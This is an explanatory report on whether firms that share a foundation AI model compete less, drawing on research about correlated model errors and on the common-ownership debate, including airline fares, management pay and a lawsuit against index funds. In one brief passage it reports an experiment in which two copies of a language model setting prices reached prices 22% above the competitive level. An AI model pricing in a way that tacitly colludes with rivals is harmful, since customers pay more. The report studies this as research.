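# Do Competing Firms That Share an AI Model Compete Less?

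## What sharing a model means, and what counts as softer competition

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. The main examples are language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Few companies have the data, computing power and staff to train a leading model, so most businesses pay to use another company's. Rival firms therefore get forecasts, drafts, recommendations and sometimes prices from the same few suppliers, and it is unclear whether they still compete as hard as they did when each relied on its own people. Economists have long debated a similar worry about common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in competing firms.

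AI use is still uneven. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, based on a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. The share was 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and does little for a business until somebody adapts it. They also warned that every system built on the model inherits its flaws.

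### How a firm buys one

Firms most commonly get access to a model through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets their own software send text to a model on somebody else's computers and get a reply. They pay by the token, a small chunk of text. Switching models is technically easy. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, a buyer does it by changing one string (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026). But Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that at least half of firms relied on a single model in any given month. Most of the firms that used several still sent more than 90% of their traffic to one.

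A firm can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. Or it can buy a finished product, such as a pricing assistant, from a vendor that built it on a foundation model. In that case, the firm may not know which model the product uses.

The vendor names on contracts are therefore a poor guide to which firms share a model. Claude is available directly from its developer, Anthropic, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so two rivals with different cloud providers can run the same model. Firms that seem to share a model can also be using different ones. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, imagines a hardware store and its competitor across the street that both use an AI pricing assistant, one running on a Google model and the other on an OpenAI model.

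Firms can share a model to different degrees. In the closest form, two rivals use the same model with the same prompts (the written instructions sent with a request) and the same data. Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm or on near-identical ones. In a looser form, the rivals use the same model, but each has its own prompts and sales records. In a still looser form, they buy different models from the same supplier, such as a cheap small one and an expensive large one.

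In the loosest form of sharing, rivals use different suppliers whose models were trained in similar ways. Developers draw on overlapping parts of the public internet and use similar methods, and some train a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) treated shared training data and shared foundation models as separate possible causes of similar outcomes, and found that shared data on its own seemed to make outcomes more alike.

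### Two firms, two prices

To see what "competing less" would mean, take two firms that sell similar but not identical products and, to keep the arithmetic easy, have no costs. Firm 1 sells

q1 = 12 − 2p1 + p2

units, where p1 is its own price and p2 is its rival's. Firm 2's sales follow the mirror image of this formula. If firm 1 raises its price by 1 it loses two sales, and one of them goes to firm 2.

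Firm 1's profit is p1 × q1, which for any given p2 is largest at p1 = 3 + p2/4. Firm 2 follows the same rule, and both rules hold only when both prices are 4. This is the competitive price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone (game theorists call it the one-shot Nash equilibrium). Each firm sells 8 units and earns 32. A price of 4 is well above the cost of zero, but that doesn't imply coordination. Harrington (2019) points out in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that firms can have enough market power to price above cost without coordinating.

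If a single owner set both prices, it would pick the monopoly price, which maximises the rivals' combined profit. Here that price is 6, and each firm earns 36.

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 40.5 | 27 |

Both firms would rather both charge 6 than both charge 4, but in a single round each does better by undercutting a rival that charges 6. Firm 1's best response is to cut its price to 4.5, which earns it 40.5 and leaves the rival with 27. Firm 2's best response to 4.5 is about 4.13, firm 1's to that is about 4.03, and within a few more steps both prices are back at about 4.

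Repetition changes this. Suppose each firm charges 6 for as long as the other has done so, and drops to 4 for good after any cut. A cut now gains 4.5 once and costs 4 in every later round. Write δ for the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Cutting does not pay if

4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4.5

which works out to δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53. Tacit collusion is this kind of arrangement: each firm expects its rivals to respond to a cut, that expectation keeps prices high, and nobody has agreed to anything.

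This condition looks very easy to meet. A discount factor of 0.53 corresponds to an interest rate of about 89% per round, and firms that reprice every week are far more patient than that. So why doesn't every pair of rivals end up at 6?

The firms also have to see the cut. If the rival takes two rounds to notice instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.73. The threshold also rises with the number of firms. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 study for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, shows that with identical products it is 1 − 1/n for n firms, which gives 0.50 for two firms and 0.67 for three. However, both firms charging 4 for ever is also stable, at any level of patience. Theory shows which outcomes can last but, as Ivaldi and colleagues concede, gives little indication of which one a particular industry will reach.

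### One price, several explanations

Now suppose an outsider looks at this market and sees both firms charging 5.

A price of 5 may simply be the new competitive price, as it would be if each unit came to cost 1.5 to make, or if demand grew and the 12 in the formula became 15. Each firm would then arrive at 5 on its own, and their prices would move together because the same change had affected both. This would be similar conduct without softer competition.

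Each firm may have raised its price independently, without considering how its rival might respond. This can happen because few rivals are left, or because the firm's owners also hold shares in the rival and want the firm's manager to give some weight to the rival's profit.

Perhaps the firms are colluding tacitly. A price of 5 is much easier to sustain than 6. The best cut against a rival at 5 gains only about 1.1, so a discount factor of 0.27 is enough. Or perhaps the two managers met and agreed on 5, though what the law counts as an agreement is a separate question. Economists define collusion differently from courts. For Harrington, collusion is a scheme of reward and punishment between firms, and the high price is its result. In his example, a group of firms lobbies the government for a price floor, and prices end up high without any firm colluding.

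Both firms may also have made the same mistake, a possibility that shared models make especially relevant. Say each relies on a model that estimates the demand figure at 15 when it is really 12, and each expects its rival to price on the same basis. Both charge 5. Each sells 7 units instead of the expected 10 and earns 35, which is more than the 32 it would have earned if both had used the correct figure. Had firm 1 made the mistake alone, with firm 2 still charging 4, firm 1 would have earned 30. In this example, the error lowers a firm's profit if only that firm makes it but raises it if both do, at least until somebody compares the sales with the forecast.

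Shared errors can also have the opposite effect. If both firms put the figure at 9, both charge 3 and earn 27, and customers benefit.

Softer competition means prices above the competitive price, or less rivalry in quality or innovation, whatever the cause. If both firms end up charging 5, that counts even if nobody intended it, unless the price rose because costs or demand did.

### Moving together and being wrong together

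Two firms that both read the market correctly will make similar decisions, and that is what competition should produce. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "correlated algorithms" to mean algorithms with correlated errors, where two decision-makers make the same mistakes more often than independent ones of equal accuracy would.

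Suppose two algorithms each predict whether a customer will pay the high price, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of customers and both misclassify 1%. If the two firms use the same algorithm, they agree on every customer and both misclassify 10%. Joint error rises tenfold while agreement rises only modestly, so measuring only how often the firms agree would miss most of the change.

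Evidence from test questions suggests that much of this correlation remains when firms use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard in pairs. When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered far more, since pairs in which both models were one standard deviation better than average agreed over 13 points more often. On a second leaderboard, with 349 openly available models, a shared developer added about 7 points.

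Newer models look no more independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026), 15 leading models all failed together on 3.3% of the questions in one test mix, about thirty times the rate that the average correlation between pairs would imply. The gap remained when only one model from each developer's family was included. Some of these joint failures must come from hard questions that independent experts would also get wrong, rather than from shared flaws. Still, a firm that switches suppliers to differ from its rival may end up less different than it expected. We can't infer effects on prices from these figures, though, because answering exam questions is very different from deciding what to charge.

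The result of such a measurement can depend heavily on the baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so the shared outcome can itself produce a high correlation. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

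There is a similar dispute about open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give very similar answers to creative prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, objected that the comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, which have almost nothing in common. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% passed the similarity threshold meant to signal convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which matters for rivals who share a model but write their own instructions.

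### Emails and prices

Two cases illustrate the definitions. In the first, staff at both firms draft customer emails with the same model. The emails start to sound alike and may contain the same mistakes, so the errors are correlated. Prices stay at 4 because the drafting doesn't affect them. Competition would soften only if the firms compete on writing, as two advertising agencies do, or if the model also decides which customers get a discount, in which case it is setting prices.

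Most business use of AI seems closer to writing emails than to setting prices. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in 23% of firms, mainly for writing, document analysis and searching for information. Counting how many rivals buy from one supplier would mix these uses with those that could affect competition, such as sales and marketing (52% of firms that had adopted AI) and strategy (45%).

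In the second case, both firms ask the same model what to charge and follow its answer. Some firms already use AI to set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions Delta Airlines, which has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, and a small real shop in which Anthropic let Claude choose the prices. If the model recommends a price of 4 to our two firms, competition is as hard as ever, even though they share a model and post identical prices. If it recommends 5, competition is softer. Sharing a model doesn't determine which price it will recommend. In an experiment in the same paper, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 priced against each other. Copies told to look only at the short run ended up at about the competitive price, while copies told to look further ahead ended up 22% above it.

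To compare markets of different sizes, researchers often use a collusion index, which is 0 when profits equal those at the competitive price and 1 when they equal those at the monopoly price. In the example, a price of 5 gives an index of (35 − 32) / (36 − 32), or 0.75. The index can mislead, as Lee notes, because raising prices above the monopoly level lowers profits. If both firms charged 8, each would earn 32 and the index would be 0, the same as at a price of 4, even though customers would pay twice as much.

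In the example, the competitive price can be calculated. In a real market somebody has to estimate it, usually from data that the firms hold, and much of the disagreement about shared models is about that estimate. Does the long argument over common ownership give any reason to expect softer competition from a shared supplier, or does it mostly show how hard softer competition is to prove? Would a supplier even gain if its customers stopped undercutting each other? It also matters whether a shared model can move prices from 4 towards 6 without anyone intending it, whether that has happened in experiments or in markets where rivals already share pricing software, and whether hiring, trading and product design show anything similar. If the answers are worrying, a competition authority still needs a way to measure a supplier's influence over a market, and some idea of how much influence should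 prompt it to make inquiries.

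## Common ownership: how overlapping shareholders could weaken rivalry, and what the evidence shows

A company that sells the same model to two rivals is linked to both. Large investors have been linked to rival firms for decades by owning shares in them, and economists have argued since the 1980s about whether this affects prices. Most of today's common ownership is a by-product of index funds, which buy shares in every company in a stock index. *Common Ownership* (Fox and Patel, 2021) reports that three fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together hold about 21% of a typical firm in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each of the three usually holds 4% to 9% of every listed firm in an industry.

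### The argument and its three premises

The argument is that diversified investors gain when rivals' combined profit rises, that these investors can influence managers, and that managers under their influence compete less.

The first premise is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Take the two firms whose competitive price is 4 and whose monopoly price is 6, and suppose a fund owns 30% of each. The fund earns 19.2 when both charge 4 and 21.6 when both charge 6. If firm 1 then cuts its price to 4.5 while firm 2 stays at 6, firm 1 gains less than firm 2 loses, and the fund's income falls to 20.25. An investor who owns the other 70% of firm 1 and none of firm 2 sees its income rise from 25.2 to 28.35. So firm 1's two shareholders have opposing interests in the price cut.

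Rubinstein and Yaari made an early version of this point in 1983, imagining two investors who each own one of two competing firms and buy shares in each other's firm to reach monopoly profits. Rotemberg argued in *Financial Transaction Costs and Industrial Performance* (1984) that the same outcome doesn't require a plan, because investors who dislike risk spread their money across rivals anyway, and managers may serve those investors. In the limit, where every investor holds shares in the whole market, the firms behave as a single monopoly.

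The other two premises are much harder to establish. Shareholders don't set prices. As Fox and Patel point out, American law gives them a few powers: they elect directors, approve certain extraordinary transactions such as mergers, and vote on proposals that don't bind the managers. Everything else depends on what managers choose to do.

Ederer and Tecu (2025) survey this research in *Common Ownership*, and both contributed to it. Tecu co-wrote the airline study that started the modern debate, and Ederer co-wrote the studies of managers' pay and of economy-wide losses. They acknowledge that they concentrate on studies that find harm.

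### From shareholdings to a profit weight

To predict prices from this argument, economists have to assume how a manager balances shareholders who want different things. They usually use a weighted average of the shareholders' interests.

Each investor has an ownership share in a firm, which is its fraction of the firm's profits, and a control share, which is its fraction of the influence over the firm's decisions. Write β1 and β2 for one investor's ownership shares in firms 1 and 2, γ1 for its control share in firm 1, and π1 and π2 for the two profits. The investor earns β1π1 + β2π2. The manager of firm 1 adds up these incomes over all of firm 1's investors and counts each one in proportion to its control:

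sum over investors of γ1 × (β1π1 + β2π2)

Dividing the whole expression by the number that multiplies π1 doesn't change which price is best. What remains is

π1 + k × π2, where k = (sum of γ1β2) / (sum of γ1β1)

The profit weight k is how much firm 1 values one unit of firm 2's profit relative to its own. The numerator measures how much of firm 2 belongs to the people who control firm 1, and the denominator measures how much of firm 1 they own.

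Suppose each firm has its own investor with 70% and the two share a fund with 30%. Control is the difficult quantity, and most empirical studies set it equal to ownership on the principle of one share, one vote. The investor with 70% of firm 1 owns nothing of firm 2, so it adds nothing to the numerator. That gives

k = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.155

Firm 1 now picks the price that maximises p1q1 + k × p2q2. If it raises its price by 1, one customer moves to firm 2 and pays p2 there, and firm 1 counts a fraction k of that payment as its own gain. Its best price becomes p1 = 3 + (1 + k) × p2/4. With both firms on this rule, both charge

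p = 12 / (3 − k)

which is 4 when k is 0, 6 when k is 1, and about 4.22 when k is 0.155. The shared fund has raised the price by 5.5%.

This prediction depends heavily on who holds the other 70% and on who really has control.

| The other 70% of each firm | Who controls the firm | k | Price | MHHI delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One investor per firm | The 70% investor alone | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
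| One investor per firm | Everyone, in proportion to shares | 0.155 | 4.22 | 776 |
| 70 investors per firm with 1% each, none of them in both firms | Everyone, in proportion to shares | 0.93 | 5.79 | 4,639 |
| One investor per firm | The shared fund alone | 1 | 6.00 | 5,000 |

The fund holds 30% of both firms in every row. In a real company, an investor with 70% of the votes wins every election, so the top row is arguably the most realistic for this example. The third row is closer to a typical listed company, where only the big funds hold large stakes. Under proportional control, the formula squares each investor's holding, so many small investors together count for almost nothing and the fund's interests almost entirely determine the firm's goals.

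That helps to explain why measured profit weights have grown so much. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership in America*, computed k for every pair of firms in the S&P 500. By Ederer and Tecu's account, the average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Most of these pairs aren't competitors, so the average measures the potential for harm, not actual harm. In the running example, a k of 0.7 would mean a price of about 5.22, or 30% above the competitive price. An increase that large is hard to believe for American industry in general, and the studies that estimate k from prices mostly find smaller values.

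None of this involves collusion, because each firm still chooses its price independently, though it now gives some weight to its rival's profit. Common ownership might also affect tacit collusion, but Ederer and Tecu explain that in theory it could make collusion easier or harder. A firm that cares about its rival's profit gains less from undercutting it. But the price that the firms return to after one of them cheats is also higher, so the punishment is weaker. In the running example, the smaller gain from undercutting matters slightly more, and at k = 0.155 the discount factor needed to sustain a price of 6 falls from 0.53 to 0.47.

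### The MHHI, and why it looks so large

Competition authorities usually start from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in percent. A market split equally between two firms has an HHI of 50² + 50² = 5,000. Bresnahan and Salop (1986), in *Quantifying the Competitive Effects of Production Joint Ventures*, worked on modifying the index for competitors that own parts of each other or of a joint business. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, developed the modified index into the form that later studies applied to investors, which treats ownership and control as separate quantities.

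The modified index, or MHHI, comes from the Cournot model, in which firms with identical products choose how much to produce and the market sets one price P. Let firm i have unit cost c and market share s, and let ε be the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A firm that gives weight k to each rival's profit chooses its output so that

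(P − c) / P = (s + sum over rivals of k × rival's share) / ε

The left side is the firm's margin. Multiply each firm's margin by its market share, add up over all firms, and the right side becomes

(sum of s² + sum over all pairs i, j of k × si × sj) / ε

where each pair counts twice, once from each firm's side. The sum of squares is the HHI, and the other term is the MHHI delta. In this model, then, the average margin equals the MHHI divided by the elasticity. For the two equal firms with k = 0.155, the delta is 2 × 0.155 × 50 × 50, or about 776, and the MHHI is about 5,776.

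A delta of 776 is large by the standards of merger control. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to the HHI in a market that ends up above 1,800. A merger between two firms with just under 20% of a market each would add about 776 points. Yet the price in the example rose by only 5.5%.

Part of the gap comes from applying a Cournot index to firms that set prices for products that aren't identical. Ederer and Tecu say the MHHI has an economic meaning only in a particular model of competition. Even in that model, a large rise in the index can correspond to a small rise in price. Going from 5,000 to 5,776 increases the average margin by 15.5%, so a margin of 20% of the price becomes 23.1%, and the price rises by about 4% if costs are constant. Authorities use the 100-point threshold to decide which mergers to examine more closely,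 not to forecast how far prices will rise.

### Air fares

*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, turned this theory into a policy dispute. They treated each US airline route as a separate market and computed its MHHI in each quarter. Common ownership added an average of about 2,000 points to a route's concentration in 2014. They found that fares on a route rose when its MHHI delta rose, and estimated that common ownership made fares roughly 3% to 7% higher.

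High fares could also attract investors, in which case fares would affect ownership rather than the reverse. To address this, Azar and colleagues used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal combined the two firms' airline holdings for reasons unrelated to fares, and they still found a link between common ownership and higher fares.

The most damaging objection was that the MHHI delta contains market shares, which depend on prices. Suppose the two firms have the same shareholders as before, but their managers ignore the fund. Firm 2 has a poor product, and its sales formula starts from 3 instead of 12. Firm 1 charges 3.4 and sells 6.8 units, while firm 2 charges 1.6 and sells 3.2. With the holdings that imply k = 0.155, the delta is 675. Firm 2 then improves its product until customers like it as much as firm 1's. Both firms raise their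 prices to 4 and split the market equally, and the delta rises to 776.

Firm 1's price has gone up by 18% and the index by 15%, although no shares changed hands and no manager took the fund into account. A researcher who regressed prices on the delta would find the link the theory predicts. Adding the plain HHI as a control, as Azar and colleagues did, doesn't help when every firm has the same k, because the delta is then exactly k × (10,000 − HHI), and each number determines the other.

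In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) separated the parts of the index and found that the market shares in it produced the correlation with fares, while ownership and control did not. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. Both teams also criticised how Azar and colleagues had cleaned and modelled the data. Azar and colleagues wrote two replies, and Ederer and Tecu note that the published version of the 2022 article omits several claims from an earlier draft.

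The fund managers' merger resolves part of the objection because no airline caused it. But each route's exposure to the merger still depended on the airlines' market shares there.

Directly estimating how much weight airlines give to one another's profits is better than relying on the index. Park and Seo (2019) did this with a structural model, a set of equations for what travellers want and how airlines choose fares, fitted to the data. Their results agree with those of Azar and colleagues. Azar and Ribeiro (2022) also found some weight, but much less than the holdings imply. Ruiz-Pérez (2019) got the best fit from a model in which airlines consider their shareholders' other holdings when deciding which routes to enter, but then set fares to maximize only their own profit.

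Common ownership may well affect airlines, but researchers who avoid the flawed index still disagree on whether it affects fares or the choice of routes. The original estimate of 3% to 7% shouldn't carry much weight.

The evidence on banking is also mixed. Azar, Raina and Schmalz (2021), in *Ultimate Ownership and Bank Competition*, used a method like that of the airline study and linked common ownership to lower interest rates on deposits. Grundl and Gramlich (2024), in *Assessing the Common Ownership Hypothesis in the US Banking Industry*, found no significant correlation.

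### Cereal

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, who measured the rise in profit weights, also tested whether firms act on those weights. In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021), they used a structural model. The running example roughly illustrates how such a test works.

Suppose both firms charge 5 and a researcher has already worked out from sales data how customers respond to prices. If the firms care only about their own profits (k = 0), 5 is the best price only if each unit costs 1.5 to make. The same price implies a unit cost of about 1.2 if k = 0.155, zero if k = 0.6, and −2, which is impossible, if k = 1. If the researcher could see the firms' real costs, picking the right k would be easy. Firms rarely publish them, so the researcher has to check which k implies costs that behave as real costs should, for example by not jumping whenever demand changes.

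Backus and colleagues found that cereal prices fitted a model in which each firm maximises only its own profit better than one in which firms give rivals' profits the full weight implied by shareholdings. They couldn't rule out a positive weight smaller than that. This is probably the most informative result in the literature because it tests the weighting formula as well as the direction of the effect, but it covers only prices in one industry.

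Firms can also soften competition by staying out of each other's markets. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estanol (2025) studied drugs that lose their legal protection, which lets makers of cheap generic copies enter the market. They found significantly less entry where common ownership was higher. Xie and Gerakos (2020) found that a generic maker and the brand-name company whose patent it challenges are more likely to settle if the same institutions own shares in both. A settlement can keep the generic off the market for longer, but it can also just save legal fees.

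Some researchers have looked across the whole economy instead. Boller and Scott Morton (2020), in *Testing the Theory of Common Stock Ownership*, studied additions to the S&P 500. When a company joins the index, index funds have to buy its stock, so it suddenly shares more owners with its competitors. Stock returns rose when this happened, and rose more where common ownership increased more, apparently because investors expected higher profits. Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2020), however, compared industries and found no robust link between common ownership and profitability, prices or other signs of weak competition.

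Ederer and Tecu discount cross-industry comparisons of this kind because these tend to rest on an old, now largely discredited method that infers firms' conduct from market structure. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to the original regressions of air fares on the MHHI.

### Why would a manager listen?

Even convincing evidence that common ownership affects prices would not explain how a fund's interests influence the person who sets them. In 2018 Noah Phillips, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, asked researchers "whether a clear mechanism of harm can be identified."

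Fox and Patel conclude that common ownership alone, at today's levels, wouldn't change a manager's incentives. They leave aside cases where funds talk to firms about prices or output. Shareholders with no stake in rivals want the firm to produce more than common owners do, and Fox and Patel argue that managers also prefer higher output. A fund with 4% to 9% of the votes has little power to push them to produce less.

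Index funds may not want to push for softer competition, a doubt that Fox and Patel credit to several other legal scholars. Their managers earn a small percentage of the assets they manage. If softer competition added $1 billion to the value of a manager's holdings and its fee were 0.05% a year, it would collect an extra $500,000 a year, which would have to cover the cost of intervening and the legal risk. Competing funds that track the same index would gain just as much without intervening.

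The strongest reply is that funds do very little, and that this is enough to weaken competition. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz assume that competing takes effort managers would rather avoid. Shareholders overcome this with pay tied to the firm's performance. A shareholder who owns only one firm will insist on such pay. Common owners have less reason to, so they approve pay that is generous regardless of performance, and managers compete less hard.

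In the running example, suppose each unit costs 1 to make at both firms, and an energetic manager at firm 1 could cut that to zero. Firm 1 would lower its price from 4.67 to 4.13. Its profit would rise by 7.3, and firm 2's would fall by 1.9. An investor with a stake only in firm 1 would weigh the manager's effort against a gain of 7.3, while one with equal stakes in both firms would weigh it against 5.4. The common owner still wants lower costs but has less reason to want them.

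Antón and colleagues measured how much a chief executive's wealth changes with the firm's performance. An increase in common ownership from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 10.5% drop in that sensitivity. The link also appeared when they looked only at changes in common ownership that resulted from competitors joining the S&P 500, which makes it more plausible that common ownership causes the drop.

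I'd call the weaker link between managers' pay and performance the best evidence for how common ownership could weaken rivalry, except that it doesn't directly show higher prices. If slack managers let costs rise, prices can rise while margins stay the same, so an authority that monitors margins would miss the price increase.

Fox and Patel therefore disagree with Antón and colleagues about what managers do when nobody pushes them. Fox and Patel expect them to expand, while Antón and colleagues expect them to avoid effort. Both kinds of manager surely exist, and which is more common may differ by industry.

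Funds have also used their influence directly. Shekita (2022) collected thirty cases in which common owners intervened through votes, meetings or pay. In one, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted against Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who reportedly wanted the chemical company DuPont to grow faster. Ederer and Tecu presume that this growth would have come at the expense of competitors that the three also held. That may be true, but shareholders vote against activists for many reasons. Shekita's other examples include investors who used airlines' earnings calls to urge them to cut capacity, which is harder to explain in other ways.

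Common owners may help rivals innovate. A firm that invents something useful often can't stop others from copying it, so it invests too little in research. A shareholder who also owns shares in the firms that copy it has a reason to want more. In a separate 2025 study, Antón and colleagues found that common ownership was associated with less innovation among firms that sell similar products and more among firms that use similar technology.

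### What it could cost

Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, tried to estimate the cost of common ownership to the whole US economy. They built a Cournot model of all listed American companies from 1995 to 2021. To measure how closely each pair competes, they used data on product similarity, and they calculated the profit weights from investors' reported holdings. They then compared the economy in which firms apply those weights with one in which every firm maximises only its own profit.

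In the model, common ownership raised total profits by $1.133 trillion in 2021 and cost consumers $2.399 trillion. The net loss was 13.2% of the combined gains consumers and firms would otherwise have had, up from 1.4% in 1995.

These numbers are enormous, but Ederer and Pellegrino assume that managers weigh rivals' profits and estimate the loss that would result. Their study is therefore not evidence that managers do so, and the cereal result suggests that at least some managers don't do so fully. Under weaker assumptions, the estimated loss in 2021 is 9.2% if only shareholders with at least 5% of a firm have influence. It is about 3.5% if entrenched managers can partly ignore their shareholders, which would still be a very large sum. The model leaves out tacit collusion and effects on wages, which could make the loss bigger, as well as possible benefits for innovation.

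### The Texas case

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in federal court over their holdings in coal companies. Ederer and Tecu call it the only case of its kind so far. The states rely on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids buying shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade.

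According to the complaint, three listed companies mined about 63% of the coal from Wyoming's South Powder River Basin in 2022, and the defendants together held between 30.4% and 34.1% of each. The states argued that a full merger of the three would add more than 2,000 points to the HHI and be presumptively unlawful, but they didn't calculate an MHHI.

As evidence of harm, the states say that the listed companies cut production while privately held miners did not, and that prices and the listed companies' profits rose. As evidence that the funds influenced the companies, they cite the funds' membership of investor groups committed to cutting emissions, their meetings with the coal companies, and their votes against directors whose companies disclosed too little about climate risk. In the textbook theory, common ownership can weaken competition without any agreement, but the states allege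 that the three funds agreed among themselves to push coal output down.

On 1 August 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* entry, the court found dozens of specific examples of conduct that supported the states' theory, and it did not accept, at that stage, that the funds qualified for the law's protection of passive investors. In this kind of ruling the judge assumes that the allegations are true, so it does not establish whether the funds caused the cuts. BlackRock told ESG Today, in *Texas Judge Greenlights Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*, that the case rested on an "absurd theory". In court, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, BlackRock argues that coal output fell because power plants have been buying less coal for years.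 But falling demand on its own would normally push prices down, so BlackRock also needs to explain the price rises that the states allege.

Vanguard settled in February 2026, paying $29.5 million and denying any unlawful act. It promised that for five years it would not press companies to cut carbon emissions or threaten to sell shares to influence them. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists the thirteen states that were suing by then. In May 2026 BlackRock and State Street were still asking the judge to narrow the case, arguing that too many other markets lie between their investments and household electricity bills, Law360 reported.

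Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general who brought the suit, is leaving office, and his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). Even if Texas withdrew, the other twelve states could continue. A trial would be useful to economists whatever the verdict, because the court would have to examine what the funds said to the coal companies and how the companies responded.

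### Other parties that rivals share

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises about 70% of institutional investors on how to vote their shares, also has links to competing firms. Forsbacka (2024), in *The Proxy Advice Industry and Common Owners' Coordination*, found that ISS is more likely to support mergers and oppose performance-based pay where common ownership is higher. ISS sells advice and does not own the firms, so it resembles a supplier of AI models more closely than BlackRock does.

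The profit weight formula doesn't carry over unchanged to the supplier of a shared AI model. A fund has a financial stake in both rivals but only weak control over either. A model supplier's recommendation may go straight into a client's price, but the supplier usually owns none of the client's profit. In the formula, a party with no ownership adds nothing to k, however much control it has. So any effect must come either from the supplier gaining in some other way from its clients' higher profits, which depends on how it charges them, or from something other than the supplier's interests.

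Anyone who claims that a shared supplier weakens competition should expect the question Phillips put to researchers in 2018. They will need to show what the supplier recommended, whether clients followed it, and what the clients would have done otherwise. Part of this should be easier than it was for funds, because software can log every recommendation and the price that followed, while a conversation between an investor and a chief executive may leave no trace.

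Studies of shared AI models face the same statistical problem as studies of common ownership. Checking whether prices are higher where a supplier's clients have a larger combined market share could mislead, because clients' market shares depend on their prices, just as airlines' shares do, and firms with growing demand may be quicker to buy AI tools. The more convincing studies of common ownership relied on changes from outside the market, such as the merger of two fund managers or a company's entry into a stock index. For a shared model, the nearest equivalent may be an update that the supplier rolls out to all its clients on the same day, with rivals that don't use the model as the comparison group.

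## Whether a model supplier gains when its customers compete less

It is doubtful whether a company that sells advice to two rivals earns more when their prices are high, whereas the doubtful part of the argument about shareholders was whether managers listen to them.

Whether the supplier gains depends mostly on how it charges. The two firms in the earlier example each earn 32 at the competitive price of 4 and 36 at the monopoly price of 6. The table shows what a supplier collects in total from the two firms under four contracts, if nothing changes except the firms' price.

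| What the clients pay | Supplier's income when both charge 4 | Supplier's income when both charge 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed fee of 1 each | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 for every unit they sell | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% of their revenue | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 10% of their profit, through shares | 6.4 | 7.2 |

A supplier that takes a share of its clients' revenue or profit gains from softer competition without changing its terms. A supplier that charges by the unit loses a quarter of its income when its clients' price rises from 4 to 6, because their customers buy 12 units instead of 16. But if the higher price increases the clients' profits, the supplier might be able to collect part of the gain by raising its fixed fee.

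### What a fixed fee rewards

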